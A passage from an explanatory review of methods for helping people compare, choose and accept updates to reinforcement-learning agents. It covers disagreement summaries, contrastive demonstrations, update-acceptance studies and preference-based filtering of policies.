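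Disagreement viewers also saw more of each agent. Both groups watched two videos of five clips each, but every disagreement clip showed both agents, so each agent appeared in ten clips instead of five. Disagreement viewers still saw less than twice as much of each agent, because the frogs move together under the leader's control until the agents disagree. Counting only the states in which an agent is in control, disagreement viewers saw about 75 states per agent and HIGHLIGHTS viewers saw 50.

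Any of these differences could have produced some of the gain. To separate the two main ones, a researcher could run four groups:

| | Both agents in one picture | A separate video of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| States where the agents disagree | The disagreement summaries as tested | New |
| States one agent rates as important | New | The HIGHLIGHTS summaries as tested |

The researcher would fill the lower left cell by starting the second agent from each state in the first agent's HIGHLIGHTS summary and showing both agents in one picture. If that worked as well as disagreement summaries, developers would not need to search for disagreements. She would fill the upper right cell by showing the two halves of each disagreement clip one after the other.

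Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, but a later study came close to isolating the effect of which scenes are shown. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, compared simulated robots crossing a space full of people. They took three versions of one robot's policy from different stages of training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5, so they knew which robot was better in every pair. Every clip showed two robots heading for the same goal through the same crowd.

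Du and colleagues chose some of the scenes at random and found the others with a search algorithm that controls how ten simulated pedestrians move. Both robots face the same pedestrian movements. At each step, the algorithm scores the squared difference between the robots' actions. If a robot reaches its goal, the algorithm adds a score based on the squared distance between the robots' final states. This final-state score matters because two robots could score high on actions by repeatedly making opposite moves that cancel out, yet end up in nearly the same place. Over many attempts, the algorithm learns which crowd movements make the robots behave differently, and the highest-scoring run becomes the clip. The algorithm needs no Q-values and works with steering angles as well as with a fixed list of moves.

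Forty people watched the clips and picked the better robot in each. They were right in 114 of 120 answers (95 per cent) for the scenes found by the search and 65 of 120 (54 per cent) for the random scenes. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both sets of clips showed two robots in one picture, so the display can't explain the gap. Putting the robots side by side helped very little when the scene was random. Solomon and colleagues likewise found that side-by-side demonstrations worked better on a board chosen for contrast than on a random one.

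This makes it more likely that the choice of states contributed to the Frogger result. It doesn't show how much, because Du and colleagues used random scenes as their baseline and HIGHLIGHTS usually does better than random clips. It also doesn't show whether disagreement clips would work as well in separate videos.

A weakness of the search is that it looks for the crowd movements that separate the robots most, regardless of how likely those movements are or which robot does better. The stronger robot evidently looked better in nearly all the chosen clips. But with two robots of similar skill, the search might choose a rare scene in which the better robot gets stuck behind a group of people and the worse one gets past.

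People noticed that the searched scenes were easier, and rated 56 per cent of those comparisons "very easy", against 28 per cent for random scenes. Even 28 per cent is high, because people choosing from random scenes did barely better than chance.

Evidence on how to display the agents is less direct. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a joint summary of a team of agents with side-by-side graphs of each agent. People answered questions about the team better with the joint summary, in about the same time. With separate graphs, they had to work out how the agents coordinated, and each agent's most likely sequence of tasks might not match what the team would most likely do together. This result may not apply to a buyer choosing between agents, because the agents in the study worked together. The joint summary also came with a table and a list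 of rules, so combining the agents in one display may not fully explain its advantage.

### How far five clips can mislead

Each method produced only one summary for each agent or pair, and everyone in a group watched the same clips, so one unlucky clip could affect the whole group's answers. Testing 74 people gives a good estimate of how people respond to those videos, but a much weaker estimate of how they would respond to another set made with the same algorithm.

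This seems to have happened in Frogger, where a single clip made the expert look indecisive to some HIGHLIGHTS viewers. Both comparisons with a 49-point gap included the expert's HIGHLIGHTS video, and the gap was half as large in the only comparison without it. But the agents in that comparison were also much closer in skill, which could explain the smaller gap equally well. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have to make several summaries of the expert from different simulated games and show them to different people.

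Disagreement summaries can also favour the weaker agent by chance. Suppose the stronger agent does better in 70 per cent of all disagreements, and the algorithm picks clips at random. With five clips, the weaker agent has a 16 per cent chance of doing better in most of them. With ten clips, as in the Frogger experiment, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, plus a 10 per cent chance of a tie.

The algorithm doesn't pick clips at random, so its errors would follow a different pattern. Suppose the weaker agent usually does slightly worse than the other but occasionally gains a lot through a reckless jump. Ranking disagreements by their consequences would favour the jumps, and collecting more games would only add more of them. Showing a count of which agent came out ahead across every disagreement in the simulation, alongside the clips, would help viewers tell whether the clips are typical.

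The Highway videos show how this affects traits. If SocialDistance spent 80 per cent of its time in the bottom lane, there would be about a one-in-three chance that five clips taken at random times would all show it there. A viewer could not tell from those clips that it ever drove in another lane.

### When a complete description works better

Disagreement summaries are based on the assumption that people learn more from seeing where two agents differ than from full descriptions of both. Narayanan and colleagues tested a related assumption in their maze study and found little support for it.

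People in that study memorised the rule followed by a player called Alice. She moved up in the half of the maze with low vertical positions and down in the other half, and she stayed put if something blocked her. The decision trees, diagrams that lead through yes-or-no questions to an answer, described another player, Bob. Where Bob did the same as Alice, the contrastive tree referred the reader to her rule, while the complete tree showed his move.

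Narayanan and colleagues generated Bob's policies from random logical rules and kept those for which both types of tree were at least 99 per cent accurate. Small trees had three levels of questions and four or five end points, while large ones had five levels and nine or ten end points. After exclusions, 51 people remained. Each answered eight questions, one for each type of tree in each of the four size combinations below.

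| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | Felt easier with | Right with complete tree | Right with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |

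Response time was the main measure, because most answers were right with either tree. No difference in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 answers per figure, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction. The contrastive tree had higher accuracy only when it was the smaller of the two, which is when contrast is supposed to help. Narayanan and colleagues expect it to do even better against complete trees that are too large for people to follow, as a complete description of a driving agent would certainly be.

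The researchers suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. Forgetting it can't have been the main problem, since 98 per cent of participants recalled it correctly halfway through the contrastive questions.

Viewers of a disagreement summary don't have to memorise anything, because both agents are on the screen. Their task is also different. Narayanan and colleagues point out that their participants predicted one agent's behaviour by comparing it with a policy they already knew, while Amitai and Amir's participants chose between two unfamiliar agents. A person can choose between agents by knowing only their differences, but predicting what an agent will do also requires knowing about all the other states.

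A car buyer has to choose a car and then supervise it. If both cars brake late for cyclists, no disagreement clip will show it, because the cars act the same way. The omission doesn't affect which car is better, but the buyer will have to supervise a car that brakes late, and she might have bought neither had she known. The Frogger experiment did not test for this, because participants couldn't reject both agents. Once the buyer has chosen a car, she should also see a summary of that car alone.

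That summary could also be text. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe an agent's behaviour, and 75.5 per cent of participants preferred such text to summaries made of clips. The 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* also describes an objective test, in which people read a text summary or watched a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, then picked the matching agent from three clips of about 20 seconds each. One agent pursued the goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random, so they were much easier to tell apart than two competent drivers would be. The baseline was again a summary of a single agent. A more useful test for a buyer would compare text with disagreement summaries, use agents as similar as ClearLane and SocialDistance, and allow "neither" as an answer.

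## Deciding whether to accept an updated agent

A buyer who has chosen a car may soon have to choose between the agent she knows and an updated version. Suppose she takes the wheel whenever the fast agent passes a cyclist too closely, and the developer changes the agent to fit her corrections. The new version may give cyclists more room, but it may also have learned to brake for parked bicycles. Solomon and colleagues note that updates can fail in this way because the reward doesn't accurately reflect what the user wants or because there is too little data to learn from.

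A bad update can be dangerous. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) describes a driver who installed a new beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in September 2023. On the highway, the car swerved towards the median at high speed, and the driver had to take over to avoid a crash. Several other drivers reported similar problems.

The user should accept an update if the new policy's value to her, $V^H$, is higher than the old policy's. She can't calculate that value, and she may assume that an updated agent is better before she has seen it drive.

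### Why people expect an update to help

*The Revision Bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) found in eleven studies that people rate revised things more highly even when the revision brings no objective improvement. Solomon and colleagues also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, which they expect to make users accept harmful updates.

The evidence is mixed on whether users who have corrected an agent themselves are even more inclined to believe that it has improved. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. The researchers had placed the marks by hand, which let them control the accuracy: it rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80, or fell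 from 90 to 70. About half the participants corrected the marks and believed that the system learned from their corrections between rounds, while the others only said whether the marks were right.

People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Making corrections did not significantly affect how much people thought the system had changed.

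The same experiment suggests that people notice improvements more readily than declines. Participants who saw accuracy rise by 20 points rated the change 1.37 standard deviations more positively than those who saw constant accuracy, while a 20-point fall lowered ratings by 0.50 standard deviations. This fits with participants expecting improvement. However, marking faces is a much simpler task than driving, and participants had 30 examples per round to judge from.

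Users of real products often dislike updates. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new chatbot models, found that reactions varied widely between providers and releases. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), an analysis of negative reviews of a chatbot app, users often complained that a new version was worse than an earlier one. Neither sample shows how common such disappointment is, because people chose to post and the second study left out positive reviews. These users had tried the new version before they judged it, whereas someone who has to accept or reject an update in advance has much less information.

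### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon and colleagues tested what a user should see before she decides. Their agent moved around a grid containing coloured balls, lava and a goal. It could move forward, turn left or right, or pick up a ball, and a game ended at the goal or after 70 steps. The researchers gave all participants the same scoring rule:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Blue ball collected | 4 |
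| Green ball collected | 2 |
| Red ball collected | −2 |
| Step into lava | −3 |
| Each step | −0.1 |

An agent that collects one blue and one green ball and reaches the goal in 30 steps earns 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 points.

The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights for the balls and hazards. After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant completed five rounds. In each round, she watched the current agent play on one board, then reviewed its moves and gave a better action wherever she disagreed. Without retraining the agent, the system proposed the policy, among those similar to the current one, whose actions matched the largest number of her corrections so far. She then saw a demonstration and accepted or rejected the proposal.

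The study recruited 308 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, the researchers analysed 280. They had assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A text notice, with no demonstration and no choice |
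| Same board | 62 | Old and new policy side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Old and new policy side by side on one of 18 varied boards, drawn at random |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Old and new policy side by side on the board where their scores differed most |

Before the comparisons, the researchers told participants that updates can make an agent worse. A car owner is more likely to get release notes that list improvements, so people may be more inclined to accept updates outside the laboratory.

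### Spotting the harmful updates

Solomon and colleagues defined a correct choice in two ways. One counted the policy that scored higher on the board the participant had corrected. The other counted the policy with the higher average over all 18 boards, which comes closer to what an owner needs to know. Their main comparison is between the same-board and salient-contrast groups:

| Better policy judged by | Update | Same board | Salient contrast | *p*-value |
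|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 boards | Harmful | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct | 0.0002 |
| Corrected board only | Helpful | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct | 0.004 |

Salient contrast had only a minor advantage when people judged helpful updates over 18 boards, and there was no reliable difference when they judged harmful updates on the corrected board. Most of its benefit therefore came from getting people to reject bad updates.

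The published test statistic for the top row matches 29 correct choices out of 69 and 56 out of 77, or roughly one harmful update per participant. Solomon and colleagues evidently pooled all the choices and treated them as independent, although some people must have contributed several, so the *p*-values are somewhat too low. The gap of 31 percentage points would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the smaller differences might not.

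Solomon and colleagues attribute the 42 per cent to people's habit of assuming that an update helps. Another explanation is that the corrected board misled people. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65 per cent raised the average over 18 boards. So at least 9 per cent of updates, or about a quarter of those that didn't help overall, helped on the corrected board. Someone who accepted one of these after watching the corrected board had interpreted the demonstration correctly.

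This is likely because the system searched for a policy that matched the participant's corrections and then, in the same-board condition, showed her the board those corrections came from. This is like testing a pupil on the same questions used to coach her.

The control group's results can't show which explanation is right, because its members never chose whether to accept an update. Their 65 per cent is the accuracy of accepting every update. Over all updates, judged by the 18-board average, the salient-contrast group was significantly more accurate than both the control group (*p* < 0.0001) and the same-board group (*p* = 0.003). On the corrected board, the same-board group's lead over automatic acceptance was not significant (*p* = 0.088). A further group that read a notice and then chose would test the assumption directly.

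### What the random board adds

The random-board and salient-contrast groups both watched two policies side by side in the same layout. The random-board group, which usually saw an unfamiliar board, judged updates less accurately over the 18 boards (*p* < 0.0001). The salient-contrast group's higher accuracy therefore came from the choice of board.

A randomly chosen board may not help a viewer decide whether to accept the update. If the old and new policies score the same on 12 of the 18 boards, she has a two-in-three chance of getting a board that gives her no reason to prefer either. She must then rely on what she already believed, and she will accept the update if she believed that updates help.

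The six policies in the study had different priorities from the start, so there was usually a difference to find. A real update might change an agent's behaviour only in a rare situation, which could easily be absent from a set of 18 boards.

### Better agents and more delegation

Better choices over five rounds should produce a better agent. The final agents in the salient-contrast group averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, against 9.02 in the random-board group (*p* = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control group (*p* < 0.0001). Solomon and colleagues report no significant lead for the salient-contrast group over the same-board group. Even its 1.66-point lead over the control group is worth less than one green ball, and part of that lead may come from having a choice at all.

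At the end, each participant chose whether to play the next game herself or let her agent play it, with a cash bonus that depended on the score. People in the salient-contrast group chose the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (*p* = 0.02), but not compared with the same-board group (*p* = 0.068) or the control group (*p* = 0.078). These were one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values, so the evidence that this group delegated more is weak.

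More delegation is good only if the agent plays well enough. Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who played themselves (*p* = 0.006), which is a more useful result than an increase in delegation. The other groups showed no such pattern. Whether someone should delegate also depends on how well they play, and most participants rated themselves above the agent. On a scale where 4 means equal skill, the average rating of the agent was 3.64 with salient contrast, 3.13 with the same board and 3.09 in the control group. Comparing each agent's score with its user's own score would show how many people made the right decision.

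Satisfaction ratings did not reveal the advantage of salient contrast. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. When asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, people preferred the same board (5.06, against 4.55 for salient contrast and 4.47 for the random board), which does show the effect of their corrections most directly. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both the same board and salient contrast, but did not test this.

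### The scoring rule behind the salient board

The system found the salient board by scoring both policies with the rule participants had been given as their goal. It could also have averaged those scores over all 18 boards, then told participants which policy was better or rejected harmful updates without asking them. The study shows that people can interpret a well-chosen contrast, but not that a system can choose one without knowing what the user wants.

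Which board to show a user depends on how she weighs the outcomes. Suppose that on one board the updated agent collects an extra green ball but steps into lava once more, a change of 2 − 3 = −1 point. On another board, it leaves a blue ball behind but saves ten steps, a change of −4 + 1 = −3. The study's rule would select the second board, where the score changes more. But a user who would deduct 10 points for lava should see the first board, because by her weights the change there is 2 − 10 = −8.

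Even with the right weights, the policy that does better on the board with the largest difference can be worse on average. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 8 on the last, it raises the average by half a point, but the demonstration shows only the loss. A sensible user would reject this helpful update. Solomon and colleagues don't report how often the result on the salient board disagreed with the average. Counting the boards on which each policy did better would help here too, but it also requires the scoring rule.

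### Choosing a contrast when the goal is unknown

No later study appears to have tested salient contrast with a goal that the system had to work out for itself. One partial solution follows from the form of the scoring rule. The study's rule is a weighted sum, so the change in score on board *b* is

$$\Delta(b) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[f_i^{\text{new}}(b) - f_i^{\text{old}}(b)\big]$$

where $f_i$ counts an event, such as steps into lava, and $w_i$ is the user's weight for it. A system that doesn't know the weights can still count the events. It could show the board with the largest change in lava steps, then the board with the largest change in blue balls, and so on, which here would take at most five demonstrations. The user would apply her own weights as she watched. Like reward bars, these demonstrations would miss any event that the developer never thought to count.

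A system can also look for differences in behaviour alone, as Du and colleagues did with robots in a crowd. That worked when one robot was more skilled than the other, but when an update changes an agent's priorities, the user may care about a subtle difference in behaviour and not about a striking one.

The system has already used the user's corrections to infer her goal and choose the update. If it inferred the wrong goal, a demonstration chosen using that goal would probably hide the mistake. Checking the new policy against corrections held back from the update would be a fairer test, but only for situations like the ones she corrected.

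The actions she didn't correct may be more useful. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines an update as locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusts the system and the old version was right. For agents, this suggests showing her the states where she didn't correct the old agent's action and the new agent acts differently. The system can find those states without a scoring rule. Some changes will be harmless, and she may have missed an error in the old behaviour, so she still has to judge each one.

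Compatibility also matters because owners supervise their cars. If the old agent brakes late at roundabouts, its owner learns to watch for that. An update might fix the roundabouts but make the car slower to react at junctions, where she has stopped paying attention. The new agent could be better on its own and still be less safe with her supervising it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that, on a simulated assembly line, more accurate but incompatible updates can make a human and an AI system perform worse together.

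Another approach is to infer the update's goal. *IR³* (2026) compares a policy before and after tuning and infers a reward that would explain the shift. A policy trained on the inferred reward was about half as far from the tuned policy as the original was (a divergence of 0.024 instead of 0.046), so the inferred reward captured much, but not all, of the change. The inferred reward describes the update's goal, which may differ from the user's. But a car owner who read that her update now gives more weight to speed would know what to look for in the demonstration.

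The system could instead learn the user's goal before proposing any update. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface in which users compare groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. Ten people with reinforcement-learning experience used this interface and a pairwise one for 21 minutes each. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 17 per cent of the time, and the paper does not report the difference as statistically significant.

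### Telling users what has changed

People can judge an update only if they know it happened. Mohanty and colleagues gave people search results from either an old or a new face-recognition model without saying which, and found that they had trouble noticing the change. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a name for changes that noticeably alter a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. Its definition includes changes to a safety filter or to the rules that route requests between models, even if the model itself stays the same. Likewise, new software around an unchanged policy could change a car's behaviour.

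Listing every change would not help much either. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that telling users about every change overloads them, while telling them nothing leaves them relying on what they learned about an earlier version. They propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, with thresholds that can differ between the people who use it and the people who oversee it. Deciding which changes are large enough again requires knowing what the user cares about. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with a medical example but did not test it on users.

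Developers already compare agents before and after an update for their own use. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ran a software agent on the same 100 programming tasks before and after further training. The new version solved 18 tasks that the old one had failed and failed one that the old one had solved. This net gain of 17 tasks seems to clearly favor accepting the update, unless a particular user needs the one task that the new version now fails. The tests that come with each task define success, so this comparison also depends on a known scoring rule.

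For part of the analysis, a language model read 30 pairs of transcripts, picked a winner in each and labelled the changes in behaviour. Labels such as "shorter" or "fewer tool calls" could help users find differences without a score, if someone checked that the labels were accurate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines whether training, in individual states, strengthens moves the policy already preferred, brings out correct moves it rarely made, or reinforces wrong ones. Those categories would help users, but sorting moves into them requires knowing which moves are correct.

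Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that when an update changed an AI model's explanations, people's trust and satisfaction could change, but their tendency to follow the model's recommendations did not. A study of update displays therefore needs to record which version people choose, as Solomon and colleagues did.

An owner who accepts an update and regrets it can go back if the developer has kept the old version. Going back is harder once the agent has also learned from other people's corrections. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tried to remove one user's corrections from a robot that several people had taught. Retraining in a single pass on everyone else's corrections failed because it lost the original training order, and it pulled the robot towards whichever user came first in each round. Replaying the training reproduced the robot that would have existed without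 that user, so a developer who wants to offer this kind of undo has to record the order in which corrections arrive.

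## Choosing among more than two agents

A developer who keeps every old version soon has more than two agents to compare, and a car buyer usually has several cars to choose from. Disagreement summaries cover only one pair at a time. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each agent also takes a turn as leader, so every pair needs two summaries and the total is *n*(*n* − 1). At five clips per summary, the numbers grow quickly:

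| Agents | Pairs | Clips in disagreement summaries | Clips in separate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 | 50 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,900 | 100 |

If a clip lasts ten seconds, five agents take about 17 minutes to compare and 20 agents take more than five hours.

A buyer who only wants the best agent can skip most of the pairs. She compares two agents, keeps the better one and compares it with the next, so five agents take four comparisons and 40 clips. But one mistake can eliminate the best agent. If she judges each pair correctly 90 per cent of the time and takes the agents in random order, she picks the best one only about 75 per cent of the time.

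She could also watch all five agents in one picture, each starting from the same state. With five clips per leader, she would need to watch 25 clips. But even two frogs at once were hard to follow in the Frogger videos.

### Ranking six agents by hand

A buyer may need to know more than which agent is best, because her first choice could be too expensive or arrive too late. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues therefore asked ten people to rank six agents. The agents played a larger version of noughts and crosses, on a nine-by-four board, where four in a row wins. The researchers trained one agent and made weaker copies by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They determined the true order by having each pair of agents play 1,000 games.

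Participants had two hours to rank six agents. They decided which agents should play each other, stepped through the games and could look at charts of how an agent rated each square. Two people ranked all six correctly. On average, people put 2.9 agents in the right place, while a random order would average one. Of the 31 misplaced agents, 23 were only one place out. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three placed the third-ranked agent correctly and three the fourth.

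The tournament results show why the agents in the middle of the ranking were hard to put in order. The third-ranked agent beat the fourth in 526 of 1,000 games, so a person who watched one game had a 47 per cent chance of seeing the weaker agent win. She would need to watch roughly 1,000 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the stronger agent win the majority.

The same two agents performed very differently against the fifth-ranked agent. The third-ranked agent won 913 games, while the fourth won only 592. Comparing every candidate with one reference agent, such as the car the buyer already owns, requires only one pairing per candidate and can reveal differences that a direct comparison misses. But the choice of reference can change the ranking. Against an opponent that moved at random, the fifth-ranked agent won 81 per cent of its games and the fourth only 73 per cent.

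People who watched many games did better than people who studied a few closely. The four who worked quickly placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, and they included both people with perfect rankings. The five who spent longer on each game averaged two. One person with a perfect ranking watched 34 games, and the weaker agent won about a quarter of them. This person saw the worst agent beat the best once, but also saw the best beat the worst four times. Another participant saw the best agent only once, in a game it lost, and ranked it no higher than third. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so those who worked quickly may have been better at the task anyway.

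One participant made a fairer comparison by hand, opening a game for each agent against the same opponent, with the same player moving first, and advancing all the games two moves at a time. This took 357 switches between agents. The participant corrected one wrong idea about how to read the charts this way, but still put the two best agents in the wrong order.

After each game, participants also rated both players' expertise from 1 to 5. Dodge and colleagues found that the average ratings followed the agents' true quality more closely than the rankings did. A user could rate 20 agents with 20 judgements instead of 190 pairwise comparisons. However, the study averaged ratings over ten people, and a single user's ratings would be less reliable.

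### Dropping agents that are worse all round

The board-game agents had one correct ranking because everybody wanted them to win. Buyers with different priorities will rank the same cars differently, but they may still agree on which cars to rule out. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each policy by a few attributes and removes any policy that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

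Suppose three more agents join the fast and cautious ones from the driving example. The buyer wants fewer minutes and fewer close passes.

| Agent | Minutes | Close passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 2 | Keep |
| Middle | 22 | 1 | Keep |
| Cautious | 25 | 0 | Keep |
| Fourth | 21 | 2 | Drop: the fast agent takes less time, with as many passes |
| Fifth | 26 | 1 | Drop: the middle agent takes less time, with as many passes |

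Three agents make three pairs, so the buyer has 30 clips to watch instead of 100.

Her answers can then narrow down her priorities. Suppose she assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and an unknown penalty *w* to each close pass. The fast agent's total penalty is 20 + 2*w*, the middle agent's is 22 + *w* and the cautious agent's is 25. If she prefers the middle agent to the fast one, *w* is above 2. If she also prefers it to the cautious one, *w* is below 3. These two answers are enough to choose the middle agent without asking her for the value of *w*.

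People don't answer this consistently, so Milani and colleagues treat each answer as evidence, not as a firm limit. They assume that a user prefers policy *i* to policy *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v_i - v_j)}}$$

where $v_i$ is the weighted sum of policy *i*'s attributes and β sets how reliably the user picks the policy with the higher sum. If *w* is 2.5 and β is 1, the middle agent is half a point better than the cautious one, and the user picks it 62 per cent of the time. After each answer, the algorithm shifts its estimated weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely. It keeps several estimates and asks about pairs where the answer would tell it most.

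The algorithm, named PASTEL, also uses the estimated weights to create new policies, which a car buyer can't do. It swaps and alters parts of existing policies, then asks about the new ones too. The policies are decision trees, and the four attributes are the total reward, the depth of the tree, its number of end points, and whether it uses a particular input or action. Only the reward depends on how well the agent does its task. A car buyer would need attributes that describe the driving, such as the number of close passes.

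Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (20 questions) and steering round potholes (40 questions). A program simulated all the users, answering the questions with 35 different sets of weights. The table gives the average match between the recommended policy and the simulated user's true weights. A score of 1 means the best policy a search could find for those weights, and 0 means the worst.

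| Version of the algorithm | Pole | Potholes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Without removing dominated policies | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Choosing only from the initial policies | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| Asking about random pairs | 0.988 | 0.971 |

The version that chooses only from the initial policies is closest to a buyer's situation, but it did noticeably worse than the complete algorithm. Removing dominated policies improved the match only slightly, so its main benefit is that the user has fewer policies to inspect. Random questions worked about as well as carefully chosen ones, so a simpler tool could use them instead.

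These tests can't show whether the attributes capture what people want, because the simulated users cared only about those attributes. Milani and colleagues also report that the algorithm handles noisy answers. That result is hard to interpret, since they made the test "harder" by raising β, which in their formula makes the answers more consistent.

Removing an agent is risky if the list of attributes is incomplete. The fourth car takes one minute longer than the fast car, but it might give cyclists more room, and a buyer who cares about that would never see it. The one-minute difference could also be chance if the developer measured only a few trips. Adding attributes makes the list more complete, but fewer agents are then removed. If the attributes of five agents vary independently, an average of 2.3 agents remain with two attributes, 3.3 with three and 4.1 with four.

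### Policies trained to cover the trade-offs

The filter sometimes removes nothing, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning. There, the developer keeps the rewards for time, room and other objectives separate and trains a set of policies, each with a different balance between them. If one policy in the final set does better than another on one objective, it does worse on a different one. A set of 100 policies has 4,950 pairs to compare.

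In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) group the policies so that a user can see the main patterns without examining every policy. With ten groups of ten, she could compare one representative from each group (45 pairs), then pick a group and compare its members (another 45 pairs). In four test environments, their method outperformed k-medoids, a standard technique that builds each group around its most typical member. These tests compared algorithms, so they don't show that users choose better with the groups than without them.

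A user who sees only the averages for each objective may think two policies are interchangeable when they aren't. Two cars could each average 22 minutes and one close pass per trip, even though one squeezes past lorries on the motorway and the other past cyclists in town. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) note that users usually get only these averages, and propose measurements and charts to find policies whose behaviour differs more than their averages suggest. A developer could reserve the limited supply of disagreement clips for those policies. They also warn that when developers combine the objectives into one reward, a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy. Policies next to each other on a list sorted by weight may therefore drive very differently.

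*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) looks for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every trade-off in a given family. The family consists of the generalised means of *k* scores:

$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \quad p \le 1$$

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the lowest score counts. In an α-approximate portfolio, for every *p*, the best member reaches at least a fraction α of the best possible value.

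Suppose passengers and cyclists each score two policies. Passengers give the first policy 9 and the second 6, while cyclists give the first 3 and the second 5. The first has the higher average (6 against 5.5), and the second has the higher minimum (5 against 3). For every *p*, the second reaches at least about 92 per cent of the better value, so a developer satisfied with 90 per cent could offer only the second. But a small portfolio can cover the whole family of means and still lack the policy that a particular user wants, because these means ignore which group gave each score. A passenger who gave cyclists no weight would get a policy she scores at 6 when one she scores at 9 was available.

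### Comparing groups of clips

While the methods so far reduce the number of policies, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the number of questions by letting a person judge many clips at once. A round of 200 clips contains 19,900 possible pairs, too many for anyone to judge them all. The user says which behaviour comes closer to what she wants, a program learns a reward from her answers, the agent trains on that reward, and new clips appear.

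The display has two linked parts. The left part is a circular chart. Each segment of its innermost ring represents one clip, and segments further out represent groups of similar clips, with larger groups nearer the edge. Clicking a segment selects that clip or group. The right part plays two selected groups of clips, and the user can move clips between them before choosing the group she prefers. Coloured lines across the chart link clips she has already compared. Grey lines mark suggested new comparisons, where three separately trained reward models disagree.

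The software groups clips by similarity, first aligning them in time so it can match a slow movement with a faster version of the same one. It then turns each of the user's answers into several preferences. If the user compares a group of eight clips with a group of five, the software draws eight pairs from the two groups, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers also tried using all 40 pairs, but the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

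In the ten-person study mentioned earlier, participants trained a simulated hopping robot to move forward. The group display produced 86.7 per cent more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time, and a slightly smaller share of them were wrong (10.8 per cent against 12.8). One answer can count as eight preferences, so participants did not necessarily make that many more judgements. The trained robots earned an average of 1,043 points with the group display and 648 with pairs, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Participants found the group display more efficient and more useful, but harder to use.

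A larger test used simulated users on six tasks. Users who explored the clips and compared groups produced agents with 69 per cent higher normalized returns than users who compared pairs (*p* = 0.009). The advantage was no longer statistically significant when both kinds of user supplied the same number of preferences (*p* = 0.078), so some of the benefit seems to come from collecting more preferences in the same number of comparisons.

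Someone giving training feedback makes hundreds of small judgements about clips from one agent that is still learning, and can correct a mistaken impression in the next round. A buyer choosing among finished agents makes one decision about whole policies, which will not change in response to her answers. She also can't choose an agent just by deciding which group of clips she prefers, since a group of emergency stops might contain clips from every car.

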